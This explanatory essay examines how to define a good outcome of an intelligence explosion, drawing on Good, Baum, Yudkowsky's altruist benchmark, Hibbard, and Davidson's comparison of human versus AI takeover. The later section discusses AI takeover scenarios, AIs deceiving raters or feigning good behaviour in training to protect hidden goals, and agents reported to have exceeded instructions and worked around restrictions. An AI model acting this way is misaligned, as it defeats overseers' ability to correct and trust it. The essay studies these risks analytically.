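# Defining a good outcome of an intelligence explosion for diverse human groups and sentient beings

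## What counts as a good outcome, and compared with what?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which AI systems keep improving AI systems until they far exceed humans. The British statistician Irving John Good introduced the idea in 1965, and his paper on it, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, appeared in a volume dated 1966. Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. If humans designed the first such machine, it could therefore design one better than itself, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

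The reasoning assumes first that the machines use their ability, which takes computers, time and either someone's permission or nobody able to refuse it. It also assumes that the gains from one generation to the next don't shrink so fast that the process stalls. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument doesn't establish what the machines would do with their intelligence. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but his famous conclusion came with the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit that condition, though Gizmodo includes it.

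AI already does some of the work of improving AI. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October, up from 23% in March. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two leading models could match a training technique that humans had recently invented, and the better model reached only 15% of the human method's gain. Forecasters draw opposite lessons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*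 (2026), noted that a naive extrapolation leads to fully self-improving AI in under a year, while Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, pointed to internal OpenAI and Google data in which AI falls far short of the forecasts of imminent superintelligence.

A superintelligence is an intelligence far above the best humans in practically every field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* that one might cure diseases, bring about world peace, lengthen lives, and end shortages of food and energy. The FAQ also describes a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness, which finds it easier to rewire human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world they would enjoy. This outcome would be very good under some definitions of "good", so the definition needs to be chosen carefully.

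### Four baselines

"Good" here is a comparison, and the literature uses at least four things to compare with.

Life today is the easiest of the four baselines to use, because it is the only one we can observe. It is also a low bar. Technology has raised the quality of life before, and an outcome could be better than the present just because medicine had improved.

A future without an explosion is harder to picture. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests imagining everything that people would discover and build by 2125 if progress continued at the rate of the last century. The paper argues that an explosion would compress those hundred years of progress into fewer than ten. The two futures can be compared in two ways, which can give different results. At the same date, say 2045, the future with an explosion is many decades ahead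 in medicine and wealth. If they are compared at the same level of technology, that lead disappears and only the effect of haste remains. The paper illustrates this effect by replaying the twentieth century at ten times the speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. It argues that such speed brings distinctive difficulties, but does not claim that the fast route is worse. There is also a case for the fast route. Most people alive now would die before 2125 if progress stayed slow. The baseline also covers a range of futures, some of them terrible, because the slow century carries its own risks of nuclear war and engineered plagues, which MIRI counts among the dangers that a superintelligence could help to remove.

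Under the altruist benchmark, an intelligence explosion started by an AI must turn out at least as well as one started by altruistic humans or their uploads (human minds running on computers). Both explosions would produce superintelligence and everything it can invent, so the resulting cures and wealth don't count in the AI's favor. The comparison depends on how well the AI steers the explosion.

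The last comparison is with the best achievable future. None of the other three can be better than it, since the world could achieve each of them. Those three have no fixed order, because a century without an intelligence explosion might leave the world worse off than it was in 2026, and altruists might make mistakes.

An invented case shows how verdicts on the same outcome can differ. Suppose an AI starts an explosion, and by 2060 poverty and most diseases are gone. Ten billion people rate their lives at 8 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.5 today. The AI makes all the major political decisions, and nobody can vote it out. People still eat meat, and factory farms hold twice as many animals as in 2026. Suppose also that without an explosion, people in 2060 would have rated their lives at 6.5 and kept the farms at their present size. Altruistic humans with the same machines would have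 raised the average rating to 8, left politics to voters and closed the farms.

| Baseline | Verdict for humans | Verdict for farmed animals |
|---|---|---|
| Life today | Pass (8 against 5.5) | Fail (twice as many in farms) |
| No explosion, same date | Pass (8 against 6.5) | Fail |
| Explosion led by altruists | Tie on satisfaction; fail if having a vote counts | Fail |
| Best achievable future | Fail | Fail |

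A supporter of this AI could say that it had made human life far better than it was, a critic could say that it had failed every test for animals and the hardest test for people, and both would be right. Choosing a baseline also doesn't settle two questions that affect entries in the table, namely whether losing the right to vote makes a life worse when the person feels fine, and whether the animals matter morally.

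### What makes a life go well

Philosophers usually sort the answers to the question of what is good for a person into three theories.

Hedonists hold that a life goes better the more pleasant experience and the less suffering it contains. After an intelligence explosion, they would look at how people feel from moment to moment, and for how long. In the invented world of 2060, they would probably see nothing wrong with the loss of the vote unless people brooded on it. They would also not object to the jars, provided the happiness was real and lasted.

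Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want, whether or not this produces any particular feeling. If someone wants to live under an elected government in 2060 and doesn't, their life is worse in that respect even if they feel cheerful. Desire theorists would therefore ask people what they want and then check whether they have it. But a superintelligence could satisfy this test either by changing the world to fit people's desires or by changing their desires to fit the world. To rule out the second method, desire theorists must say whether the desires that count are those people had before the superintelligence arrived, those they have afterwards, or those they would have if they knew more.

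The third group, objective-list theorists, hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Common entries are knowledge, friendship, achievement and control over one's own life. These theorists would judge 2060 less by the satisfaction scores than by whether people still understand anything difficult, have friends, and accomplish things that machines did not hand to them. The jars fail on nearly every entry. But somebody has to write the list, and people who live as differently as a monk and a stockbroker may not accept the same one.

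In ordinary life the choice of theory seldom matters much. People mostly want friends, enjoy having them, and would put friendship on the list. A superintelligence could produce one of these results without the others, because it could alter feelings, desires and circumstances separately. MIRI gives the example of a machine whose rule against harm defines harm as pain. It could obey the rule by changing people so that they no longer feel pain. So a definition that works well enough for a health ministry can go badly wrong as a goal for a superintelligence.

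Nobody has shown which of the theories is right, so a cautious planner might want an outcome that does tolerably well on all of them. That means combining several moral standards into one verdict. An intelligence explosion raises both this problem and the separate problem of combining many people's views, a distinction Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik draw in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*.

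### Standing, measurement and aggregation

One popular answer to such disagreements is to have the AI follow the values of society as a whole instead of those of its programmers. An example is coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that a superintelligence do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and thought longer. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) argued that this answer is incomplete because society has no single set of values for a machine to find. The result depends on choices about whose values count (standing), how they are identified (measurement) and how they are combined (aggregation).

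Standing is the choice of whose values are counted. In practice, "everyone" usually leaves some people out. About a quarter of humans are under 15 and cannot vote in any election. Future generations could vastly outnumber the living, and an AI that considers only the values of living people might let them use up what their descendants need. Animals, uploads and AIs could also be included.

Measurement is the choice of how to find out what those individuals value. People do not have one consistent set of values, so different methods can give different answers. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future. The annual rates ranged from minus 6%, which makes later gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes later gains worth nothing. Much of this spread seems to come from differences in the researchers' procedures. An AI might save for distant centuries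 if it used one procedure and spend everything now if it used another. Cows cannot answer a questionnaire, and people not yet born have no behaviour to observe either, so someone else has to speak for them.

Aggregation combines many sets of values into one. The Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785 a problem that can arise with only three voters. Suppose Ann would most like humanity to stay on Earth, then to settle space, then to move into computers. Ben ranks space first, computers second and Earth last. Cho ranks computers first, Earth second and space last. Two of the three prefer Earth to space, two prefer space to computers, and two prefer computers to Earth. Majority voting therefore produces no overall winner, and any way of choosing one, such as weighing how strongly each person feels, requires a further judgement. If AIs can vote too, an AI that makes a million copies of itself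 could outvote everyone else. But Baum compares excluding AIs merely because they would win to the disenfranchisement of the black majority in apartheid South Africa.

Baum argues that a designer cannot skip these choices and "let the AI figure it out", even if a superintelligence would understand ethics better than any human does, because the choices determine how it would do the figuring. If the AI polls people on who should count, someone has already decided whom it polls. Similarly, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Programming a fixed moral theory doesn't avoid the problem either. A utilitarian designer who tells the machine to maximise welfare must still decide whether to include the welfare of future people and of AIs. If the machine instead reasons about ethics from scratch, its designer has to supply some standard of good reasoning,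 and that standard will favour some conclusions.

The argument is convincing about the starting point, but that starting point need not be final. The male electorate did extend the vote to women, and a designer could choose an opening rule that makes such revisions easy. However, the people counted at first may never want to include others. Agreement would also shrink the problem, because if every method of measurement found the same values in everyone, there would be no differences to aggregate. Some theorists expect superintelligent minds to converge in this way, though Baum sees no reason to count on it. A rule for counting values also gives people a motive to change what the machine will count. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum notes that they could even try to do so through fertility policy or genocide.

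Baum's three choices concern ethical views, but Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* extends them to wellbeing by adding "morally relevant interests" to each. A pig has no opinion about ethics, but it has an interest in not being in pain, and on Moret's version that is enough to raise the question of its standing. Measurement then means finding out how well a life is going, and the relevant evidence depends on the theory of wellbeing. Hedonists look at feelings, desire theorists at whether wants are fulfilled, and objective list theorists at whether the life contains the things on their list.

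### Good for each, on average or in total

Simple arithmetic can show how aggregation works for wellbeing instead of opinions. In a hypothetical world of 100 people, each person has a wellbeing of 5, where zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. This world could go through any one of three intelligence explosions.

| Outcome | Who lives, and how well | Better for each of the original 100? | Average | Total |
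|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 people at 5 | – | 5 | 500 |
| Unequal boom | 90 at 9, 10 at 2 | No | 8.3 | 830 |
| Shared gain | 100 at 6 | Yes | 6 | 600 |
| Crowded world | original 100 at 6, 900 newcomers at 3 | Yes | 3.3 | 3,300 |

All three outcomes raise the total. The unequal boom has the highest average but leaves ten people worse off. In the crowded world, nobody from the original population loses anything and the total rises to more than six times what it was, but the average falls by a third. Only the shared gain passes all three tests, though it has the smallest total.

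Someone whose consent is needed for the explosion will naturally ask for the "each" standard, because a good average does not help the ten who fell to 2. The standard is demanding, since a single loser is enough to fail it. It also leaves out the 900 newcomers, who have no earlier life to compare with. Under baselines that imagine a different history, the same problem grows with time. After a few generations, an explosion led by altruists and one started by an AI would have led to entirely different people being born, so "better for each" could apply only to those alive at the start.

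A total counts every life, so it depends heavily on where the zero is set. If a life at 3 on this scale were actually slightly worse than no life at all, the 900 newcomers would lower the total and the crowded world would no longer rank first. Moving the zero doesn't change how worlds rank by average, because it shifts every average by the same amount. Digital minds make the choice of zero more pressing than it has ever been for humans, because anyone who can copy a mind can add millions of lives. A machine aiming for the highest total would have reason to do this whenever each copy's life was even a little above zero.

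## Why should an AI do at least as well as altruistic humans?

The altruist benchmark is the only one of the four baselines that compares the AI with somebody who could have taken its place. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length plan published by the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). He used "Friendly AI" to mean one that benefits humans and does not harm them, however powerful it becomes. He expected the first AI that could redesign itself to become superintelligent very fast, perhaps within hours, and to gain almost unlimited physical power. Nobody would get a second try, so the kind of mind that became superintelligent first would matter a great deal.

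A human could also be the first to become superintelligent, since an upload copied from someone's brain could redesign itself much as an AI could. The argument for choosing a human is that the upload would start with that person's values. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, a summary of the philosopher's paper, makes the cautious claim that a superintelligence developed from brain emulation would at least start with something like our values. An AI starts with whatever values its makers manage to give it. Anyone who launches an AI when a kind and sensible person could have been uploaded instead is risking other people's futures, and owes them a reason to expect that the AI will do no worse.

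Uploading a person is also risky, according to Yudkowsky, because the person may have been bad all along or self-improvement may damage a good person's morality. He wanted the AI to be so clearly trustworthy that people with a working uploading machine would still choose to let the AI self-improve first.

### Three conditions for an acceptable AI

Ideally, a Friendly AI would reach a single answer about what is good, and that answer would be the same no matter who built the AI. In case that proved impossible, Yudkowsky set three conditions for an AI design that allowed some variation.

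One condition is that the AI's idea of a good outcome must match human intuitions at least as far as those intuitions match one another. He guesses that at least 95% of people would object if an AI exterminated humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, so an AI that would do this fails the condition, as does one that cares only about cats. The condition rules out disasters but gives no guidance where people disagree, for example about eating meat.

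Some disagreements might disappear if people knew the facts. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so an AI could settle the matter by finding out which side is safer. He admits that real disputes are rarely this simple. Better evidence about what pigs feel might change some people's minds about eating bacon, but it wouldn't settle how much a pig's pain matters compared with a person's enjoyment of the meal.

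The next condition, the altruist benchmark, requires the AI's solution to be at least as good as any that a living human would develop, or that an upload would develop after improving itself to superintelligence. The AI must also be less likely to go wrong than the upload. There is an important exception for emergencies.

The remaining condition is political. Even a good design may leave open some choices that people could fight over, so what any one person could gain or lose from them has to be tiny compared with what everybody gains anyway. If everyone is about to get centuries of good health, a choice worth a year's salary to somebody is little reason to start a war. Yudkowsky also tolerates variation that nobody can predict, presumably because people can't lobby for a result they can't foresee. Elsewhere in the plan he sketches an equal division of the Solar System, which would leave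 less to fight over.

### Taking the programmer out

An AI that adopted its programmers' opinions would be unfair to everybody else. To avoid this, Yudkowsky divides a person into three layers. The bottom layer is the mental equipment that evolution has given practically all humans. The middle layer consists of differences of degree, such as how strongly someone feels a given emotion, which mostly follow a bell curve. The top layer is personality, including the beliefs and ideas a person picks up in life.

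The AI would begin by learning morality from its programmers. It would then examine how they came to hold their views and keep what it could trace to the two lower layers. The final result should contain nothing from the programmers' top layer, which he calls programmer independence. If the method works, a Baptist programmer and a Buddhist programmer would produce the same AI.

The AI also needs a description of humanity, not just of one person, which it gets by overlaying everyone's preferences. Each person's preference on some matter is like a cloud, thickest at the outcomes that satisfy that person most. Where people want roughly the same thing, the overlaid clouds form a slightly larger cloud with a clear centre that the AI can aim for. Selfish wishes each have a different centre, because Ann wants good things for Ann and Ben wants them for Ben, so overlaying eight billion of them gives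 a cloud that is thin everywhere. But Ann and Ben can both want people in general to do well, and wishes of that kind add up. Yudkowsky compares the selfish wishes to incoherent light and the shared ones to a laser beam.

Yudkowsky illustrates fairness with two children and a candy bar. The boy says he should get all of it, and the girl says they should each get half. Splitting the difference between their claims would give the boy three-quarters and reward him for asking too much, so Yudkowsky says the fair split is still half and half. He then supposes that 95% of humanity accept an even split of the Solar System as fair, while each of the other 5% thinks it fairer to own all of it. The 5% lose, because the AI settles basic fairness by majority vote, though it may compromise on other matters.

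### Do selfish aims really cancel?

One way of overlaying the children's wishes about the candy bar is to average the two splits they propose, but this gives the wrong answer. Yudkowsky gets the right answer by switching to voting. However, selfishness affects the outcome differently under the two methods. For example, suppose a hundred people have 100 hectares to divide, and sixty of them belong to the Red clan and forty to the Blue clan.

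| What each person wants | Average of all the plans | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All the land for themselves | 1 hectare each | No winner, since each plan gets one vote |
| All the land for their own clan | 1 hectare each | Reds get 1.67 hectares each, Blues get none |
| All the land for people, none for wildlife | None for wildlife | None for wildlife |

Individual selfishness cancels out, in that nobody gets more than anybody else. Clan loyalty also cancels out if people's preferences are averaged, but in a vote the larger clan gets its way. Averaging only works for things that people can divide. If the Reds want a dam that would flood the Blues' valley, the two groups can't compromise by building part of it.

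A selfish aim that everyone in the overlay shares doesn't cancel out under either method. It adds up as altruism does, and those it harms may be outside the overlay, like the wildlife in this example. Yudkowsky rightly observes that a group is likely to have fewer selfish goals in common than an individual has, but a few shared ones are enough to cause trouble when a superintelligence acts on them.

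Yudkowsky does have an answer to clan loyalty, but it relies on moral argument rather than arithmetic. Suppose someone proposes that an AI should give only half weight to the requests of people whose surnames begin with P. When listeners ask why, "Because it would make me happy" won't persuade them, so the proposer has to name something about these people that would justify treating anyone else who shared it the same way. In Yudkowsky's example, the proposer claims that they are responsible for 90% of all mime performances, which an AI could check. He thinks that humans everywhere feel this pressure to justify exceptions, and calls it moral symmetry. It would therefore belong to the bottom layer, and the AI would use it to reject the Reds' claim to the Blues' land.

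This would probably catch the crude cases, but it would help less when a group has a reason that sounds impartial. The Reds may argue that they farm the land better, and they may be right. People are also good at inventing such reasons, and Yudkowsky himself describes how humans state their morals in impartial terms and then bend them to suit themselves. An AI without that habit might judge more honestly, but it would still need a way to tell good reasons from bad ones. The overlay can't provide that if most people accept a bad reason.

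### The benchmark in numbers

Nobody can know in advance how either explosion would turn out, so the benchmark has to compare prospects. A natural way to do this is by expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Since Yudkowsky also limits the risk of failure, the AI has to pass two tests:

- its expected value is at least as high as the altruists' expected value;
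- its probability of failure is lower than theirs.

Strictly, he compares the AI with "any" living human, so it has to match the best person available and not a typical one.

All the numbers in the following example are invented, and real evidence on how people and AIs handle power could change them a great deal. Extinction is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 100. A failed intelligence explosion counts as extinction. Each year of waiting carries a 1% chance that some other catastrophe destroys humanity first.

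| Option | Chance of surviving the wait | Risk of failure | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the AI now | 100% | 10% | 80 | 72.0 |
| Altruistic uploads, if they were ready now | 100% | 15% | 90 | 76.5 |
| Altruistic uploads in 15 years | 86% | 15% | 90 | 65.8 |
| Launch a safer AI in 3 years | 97% | 4% | 80 | 74.5 |

If the uploads were ready now, the AI would be less likely to fail than they are but would have a lower expected value, so it would miss the benchmark. But if the uploads need 15 years, the AI is the better choice. With these figures, the uploads are worth waiting for only if the risk of another catastrophe is below about 0.4% a year. The best option is to spend three years making the AI safer. Another three years after that would not be worthwhile if they only reduced its risk of failure from 4% to 3%, because the expected value would fall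 to 73.1.

Yudkowsky's benchmark has an exception for cases like this. An AI that isn't clearly as safe as an upload may still go first if the extra risk is small compared with the danger of delay. The dangers he had in mind were military nanotechnology (weapons made from molecule-sized machines), biological warfare and somebody else's unfriendly AI. He also warned that people who find every such risk unacceptable may choose badly. Offered a plan with a 20% risk of catastrophe, they might prefer one with a 95% chance of a 90% risk because it has a 5% chance of no risk. The overall risk of that second plan is 85.5%.

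So a benchmark with no exception would be too demanding, but the exception is easy to abuse. The people who want to launch are often the ones who estimate the dangers of waiting, which include a rival's AI. Suppose two companies each have the AI from the first row of the table. Each can justify launching at a 10% risk of failure by pointing to the other, although they could reduce the risk to 4% by agreeing to wait three years.

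The benchmark can also be too lenient. If uploads had a 40% chance of failing, an AI with a 39% chance would pass the failure test. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* presents for discussion an argument by Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, that any powerful AI set to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous. If he is right, an AI could be no more dangerous than an upload and still be too dangerous to launch. One remedy is a fixed limit, such as forbidding any launch with a risk of failure above 1%, whether AIs or uploads go first. But that limit would rule out every option in the table, and waiting is risky too. If the chance of some other catastrophe were 1% a year, it would reach about 50% after 70 years. A sensible limit therefore has to depend on how dangerous the world is without an intelligence explosion.

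### An AI that wins on average while one group loses

A group can lose by this benchmark even if it ends up better off than before, unlike the ten people in the unequal boom. Suppose a country has 95 townspeople for every 5 reindeer herders. Everyone would become richer and healthier whether the AI or altruistic humans guided the explosion, but only the AI would cover the pastures with solar farms and move the herders into comfortable flats.

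| | Wellbeing now | After an explosion led by altruists | After an explosion led by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 townspeople | 30 | 80 | 90 |
| 5 herders | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 79.5 | 87.5 |

On average, the AI's outcome is 8 points better than the altruists'. The herders gain 10 points, but they end up 30 points below where the altruists would have left them. This fails the political condition, because the gain everyone shares is only 10 points, while the choice between the two explosions is worth 30 points to a herder, which gives the herders strong reason to fight.

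The townspeople could compensate the herders. If wellbeing could be transferred as easily as money, each townsperson would have to give up only about 1.6 points to bring the herders back to 70, and would still be far above 80. But someone would have to make the townspeople pay, and perhaps no payment could make up for the loss of a way of life.

A stricter benchmark would require every group to do at least as well under the AI as under the altruists. I think a small minority should insist on this version, but it only works if everyone compares the AI with the same altruists. Another altruist, who grew up among the herders, might have left them at 95 and the townspeople at 60. Matching the best altruist for each group separately would mean leaving the townspeople at 80 and the herders at 95, which may be impossible.

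### Which altruists?

Two equally selfless people can want very different worlds. One might use a superintelligence to abolish meat, and the other to convert everyone to their religion. So the benchmark needs a definition of "altruistic". If "altruistic" means wanting what is good for others, the benchmark depends on an account of what is good, which it was supposed to help provide.

Yudkowsky provisionally defines a Friendly AI by what individuals want. Such an AI tries to fulfil people's requests and doesn't cause anyone pain, death or personal changes without their consent. This would rule out forced conversion. It's less clear whether it would rule out meat, because that depends on whether animals count as individuals.

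He also uses people as examples, aiming for a mind like Martin Luther King's and proposing moral stress tests that would have broken Gandhi. This partly avoids the need for a definition. Someone with no theory of good chess can still test a program against a grandmaster because the rules determine who won, but there are no such rules for deciding whether King would have made a better world than the AI did.

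The people we admire also have the blind spots of their time. If altruists of 1800 had started an intelligence explosion, they might have made some of that century's prejudices permanent, and we have no reason to think that we are the first generation without any. Yudkowsky's *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), an email to two discussion lists, points out how many Americans could not vote at the start of the twentieth century, and predicts that people in the future will almost certainly regard us as barbarians too. It concludes that a civilisation has no more right than an individual to impose its morality on the next billion years. The AI should instead take from us the ability to improve morally, as people and civilisations do.

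The benchmark then becomes what today's altruists would do after learning for a very long time, rather than what they would do on their first day in power. But a change of values isn't always an improvement. If an AI announced that it had outgrown our ideas about consent, we would find it hard to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or malfunctioned. Yudkowsky's 2001 plan mentions some standards by which people choose between moralities, such as consistency, accuracy about facts and freedom from obvious bias. These standards aren't enough by themselves, because the view that nobody's pain matters is consistent and treats everyone alike. In his 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky tried to say more about which changes of mind should count.

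### Good intentions and politics

Everything so far assumes that whoever builds the AI wants it to be good for everyone. Bill Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) disputed this. Hibbard, a computer scientist, agreed that many researchers would want their AI to serve humanity, but expected wealthy organisations to get their results. These organisations could hire the researchers, buy the work or simply read it once it was public. A government could also seize the work and forbid publication, as he says happened to research on cryptography in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers that cost five billion dollars rather than on a researcher's five-thousand-dollar desktop, and to be given the goals of their owners, which would be profit for companies and political and military power for governments.

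Hibbard thought that only a strong public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests. The movement would have to win regulation, including an agency to monitor AI development, much as earlier laws stopped companies from selling dangerous cars and polluting rivers. He also thought the Friendly AI plan was too vague. It left programmers, or the AI itself, to decide what words such as "good" and "mistaken" meant, so an organisation could define them to suit itself. He argued that only a superintelligence could know most of humanity well enough to sort their minds into layers, so until one existed, the AI would learn from whatever values its owners chose.

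Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that AI regulation would fail. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code. Such a law could force bad programmers to write code that looks well organised, but it couldn't make them understand the idea behind it. He expected Congress to adopt unworkable rules, and preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers.

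In his 2003 reply, he went further and argued that there was nothing to fight over, because anyone who knows how to give an AI any values at all also knows how to give it values that fairly represent humanity. He found it hard to believe that someone with such deep understanding would use it for something as petty as profit. People without that understanding, he argued, would fail to give the AI the goals they intended and might destroy the world by accident. He also rejected the criticism's assumptions that AIs are tools that improve gradually and that officials can inspect a design to see whether it is safe.

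Hibbard thinks a selfish organisation could build a superintelligence that serves it, while Yudkowsky thinks the organisation would kill everyone, including itself. Both views give the public a strong reason to want somebody to check what the developers are doing. In practice, this depends on whether outsiders can tell a safe project from a dangerous one, and Yudkowsky's doubts about regulators are a serious concern here.

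Hibbard has been right about ownership, since the leading AIs of 2026 belong to large companies with enormous computers. Progress has also been more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. The acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic is serious, but it isn't a leap to superintelligence within hours, though such a leap could still come later. Meanwhile, the companies choose what their AIs learn to value, and they have competitors and investors to think about.

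A developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether its own AI meets the altruist benchmark, because it could pick weak altruists for the comparison or exaggerate the danger of waiting. Yudkowsky conceded that his theory was incomplete without a specification of how to teach the AI. He thought a young Friendly AI should stay out of the real world, and that if it had to act, it should probably do what its programmer said, because the programmer would understand the world better. During that period, programmer independence is promised but not yet achieved, so a great deal depends on who the programmer is and who pays the programmer's salary.

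## Would humans in charge bring about a better future than an AI?

The altruist benchmark compares an AI with people who mean well, but the human who ends up controlling a superintelligence may be the one who tried hardest to get that control. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, written for Forethought, Davidson (2025) compared a person or small group using AI to take over the world with an AI taking over for itself. He leaned towards thinking that the human takeover would be worse, though he called his argument a rough research note.

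### What made people and AIs the way they are

Davidson thinks that people fall well short of their own moral standards, and that current AI models are kinder, more patient, more honest and less selfish than people. He attributes the difference to rewards. Evolution favoured ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people learn during their lives that small selfish acts often benefit them. Society punishes the bad behaviour it finds, but people can't read each other's thoughts or watch each other all day.

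An AI first learns from a huge amount of text, which contains plenty of malice. Its developers then ask people to rate its answers and train it to give more answers like the ones those people preferred. The developers reward kindness far more often than any parent could. They can also record everything the AI does and, to some extent, monitor its thinking.

However, this training rewards answers that seem good to the raters. As AIs become better than people at a task, they may earn high ratings by fooling the raters. Davidson accepts this danger but hopes that developers can work upwards from AIs they can check. Some readers of the forum LessWrong, where he posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, saw a deeper problem. They argued that a clever AI with any long-term goal would behave well during training to protect that goal until it had the power to act on it, so we could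 learn nothing about the goal from its behaviour. Another reader asked whether anyone had evidence that an AI tricked into believing it ruled the world would stop behaving well. Nobody produced any, but good behaviour in a pretend takeover isn't much of a guide to what a far more capable model would do in a real one.

Davidson's own main worry is that AIs increasingly learn by writing software or doing research in automated environments, where a computer scores the result. Such training rewards steady progress, efficient use of resources and finishing on time. An AI with only those drives might not be cruel, but it could fill the future with well-organised activity that is of no value to anyone. He suggests training a programming AI inside a simulated company instead, and sometimes grading how it treats its colleagues and customers.

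OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that some of their agents had exceeded their instructions, including by working around restrictions. These cases look more like excessive persistence than malice. They fit Davidson's worry better than his praise for the models' manners, since an agent can be pleasant to talk to and still try to get around rules.

### Judging only those who seize power

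Most people would never try to take over the world, so a takeover is evidence about the character of whoever carried it out. The relevant comparison is therefore between the people and AIs that would take over, rather than between the average person and the average AI.

Developers try to make AIs corrigible, which means willing to accept correction and shutdown. If an AI seizes power, that part of its training has failed, and the part meant to give it good values may have failed too. An AI's values are also harder to predict than a person's. Most people like friendship, love and games, whereas an AI might care about something that people find meaningless. With such a wide range of possible values, the worst cases can be very bad.

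Davidson expects people who seize power to be unusually high in the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. He thinks they are more likely than AIs to be sadistic or vengeful. But many ruthless people are ruthless because it gets them something, and someone who already controlled the world would have less to gain from it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. The best achievable future again scores 100, but a future worse than nothing now scores below 0. The first column gives the share of people of each type, or the chance that training produces an AI of each type.

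| Type | How common | Chance of seizing power if able | Value of the future it creates | Share of takeovers by people or by AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind person | 30% | 1% | 80 | 5% |
| Selfish person | 65% | 5% | 50 | 59% |
| Cruel person | 5% | 40% | −50 | 36% |
| Kind AI | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9% |
| AI with alien values | 20% | 40% | 0 | 91% |

In this example, a randomly chosen AI would be a better ruler than a randomly chosen person, scoring 64 on average against 54. But among those who seize power, the average is about 16 for people and 7 for AIs, because kind AIs, though common, hardly ever take over.

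Davidson doubts that the link between bad values and seizing power is this strong. Whether someone takes over depends heavily on whether they respect laws and other people's freedom, and a well-meaning AI might lack that respect. If kind AIs seized power 5% of the time instead of 1%, they would carry out a third of all AI takeovers, and the average for AIs would rise to 27. If they did so about 2.4% of the time, AI and human takeovers would be equally bad on average. The comparison depends just as much on how bad a cruel ruler's future would be. If it scored −200, perhaps because the ruler tortured people on a vast scale, the average for human takeovers would fall to −38. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the argument can support little more than "might be worse".

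It is also little evidence of how an AI would compare with the altruist benchmark. A kind person scores 80 in this example, so an AI could be far better than the typical dictator and still far worse than the altruists.

### How alien, and how cruel?

The chance that an AI has alien values depends on how hard it is to give an AI the values its developers intend. Several LessWrong readers thought the real disagreement was about this difficulty. If it's easy, even an AI that broke free would probably have picked up much of what its developers wanted. If it's so hard that 90% of AIs end up with alien values, the average AI in the example scores 8 before accounting for who seizes power.

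Davidson expects AIs to care about things that people can at least understand, because the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AIs learn. One reader objected that AIs often learn a different goal from the intended one, citing a system that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. This example doesn't refute Davidson, since people understand what a ruler is, but it does show that an understandable goal can still be worthless.

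The same reader argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction, since hardly any competent person wants that. Another replied that we can't be sure, because every conqueror so far has needed other people. Hitler needed soldiers, workers and allies, but a ruler with superintelligent machines would need none of them and might even prefer AIs as companions. The first reader answered that most of what people want beyond food and safety involves other people, even if it is only their fear. The world can also recover from a dictator as long as some people survive, whereas extinction is permanent.

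One optimistic reader expected most power-hungry people to care about what happens around them and very little about other galaxies, so a dictator's surroundings might be terrible while distant places were fine. A critic replied that a dictator who wanted to live for as long as physics allows would have a reason to take the distant resources too.

There is also no sharp line between the two takeovers. A human ruler would see the world and act through AI systems, and might merge with them. This could make up for the ruler's incompetence, which Davidson regards as a major disadvantage of human rule. It could also remove the limits that old age and the need for sleep have always placed on tyrants.

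### How people and models behave when tested

Experiments can give people only a little power, but they can test how it changes behaviour. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders who decided how much money they and their followers received. Leaders could increase their own earnings by choosing options that reduced the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to do this if they had more followers or more freedom in their choices. The second study, with 240 participants, followed behaviour over time. More honest people made fewer harmful choices at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

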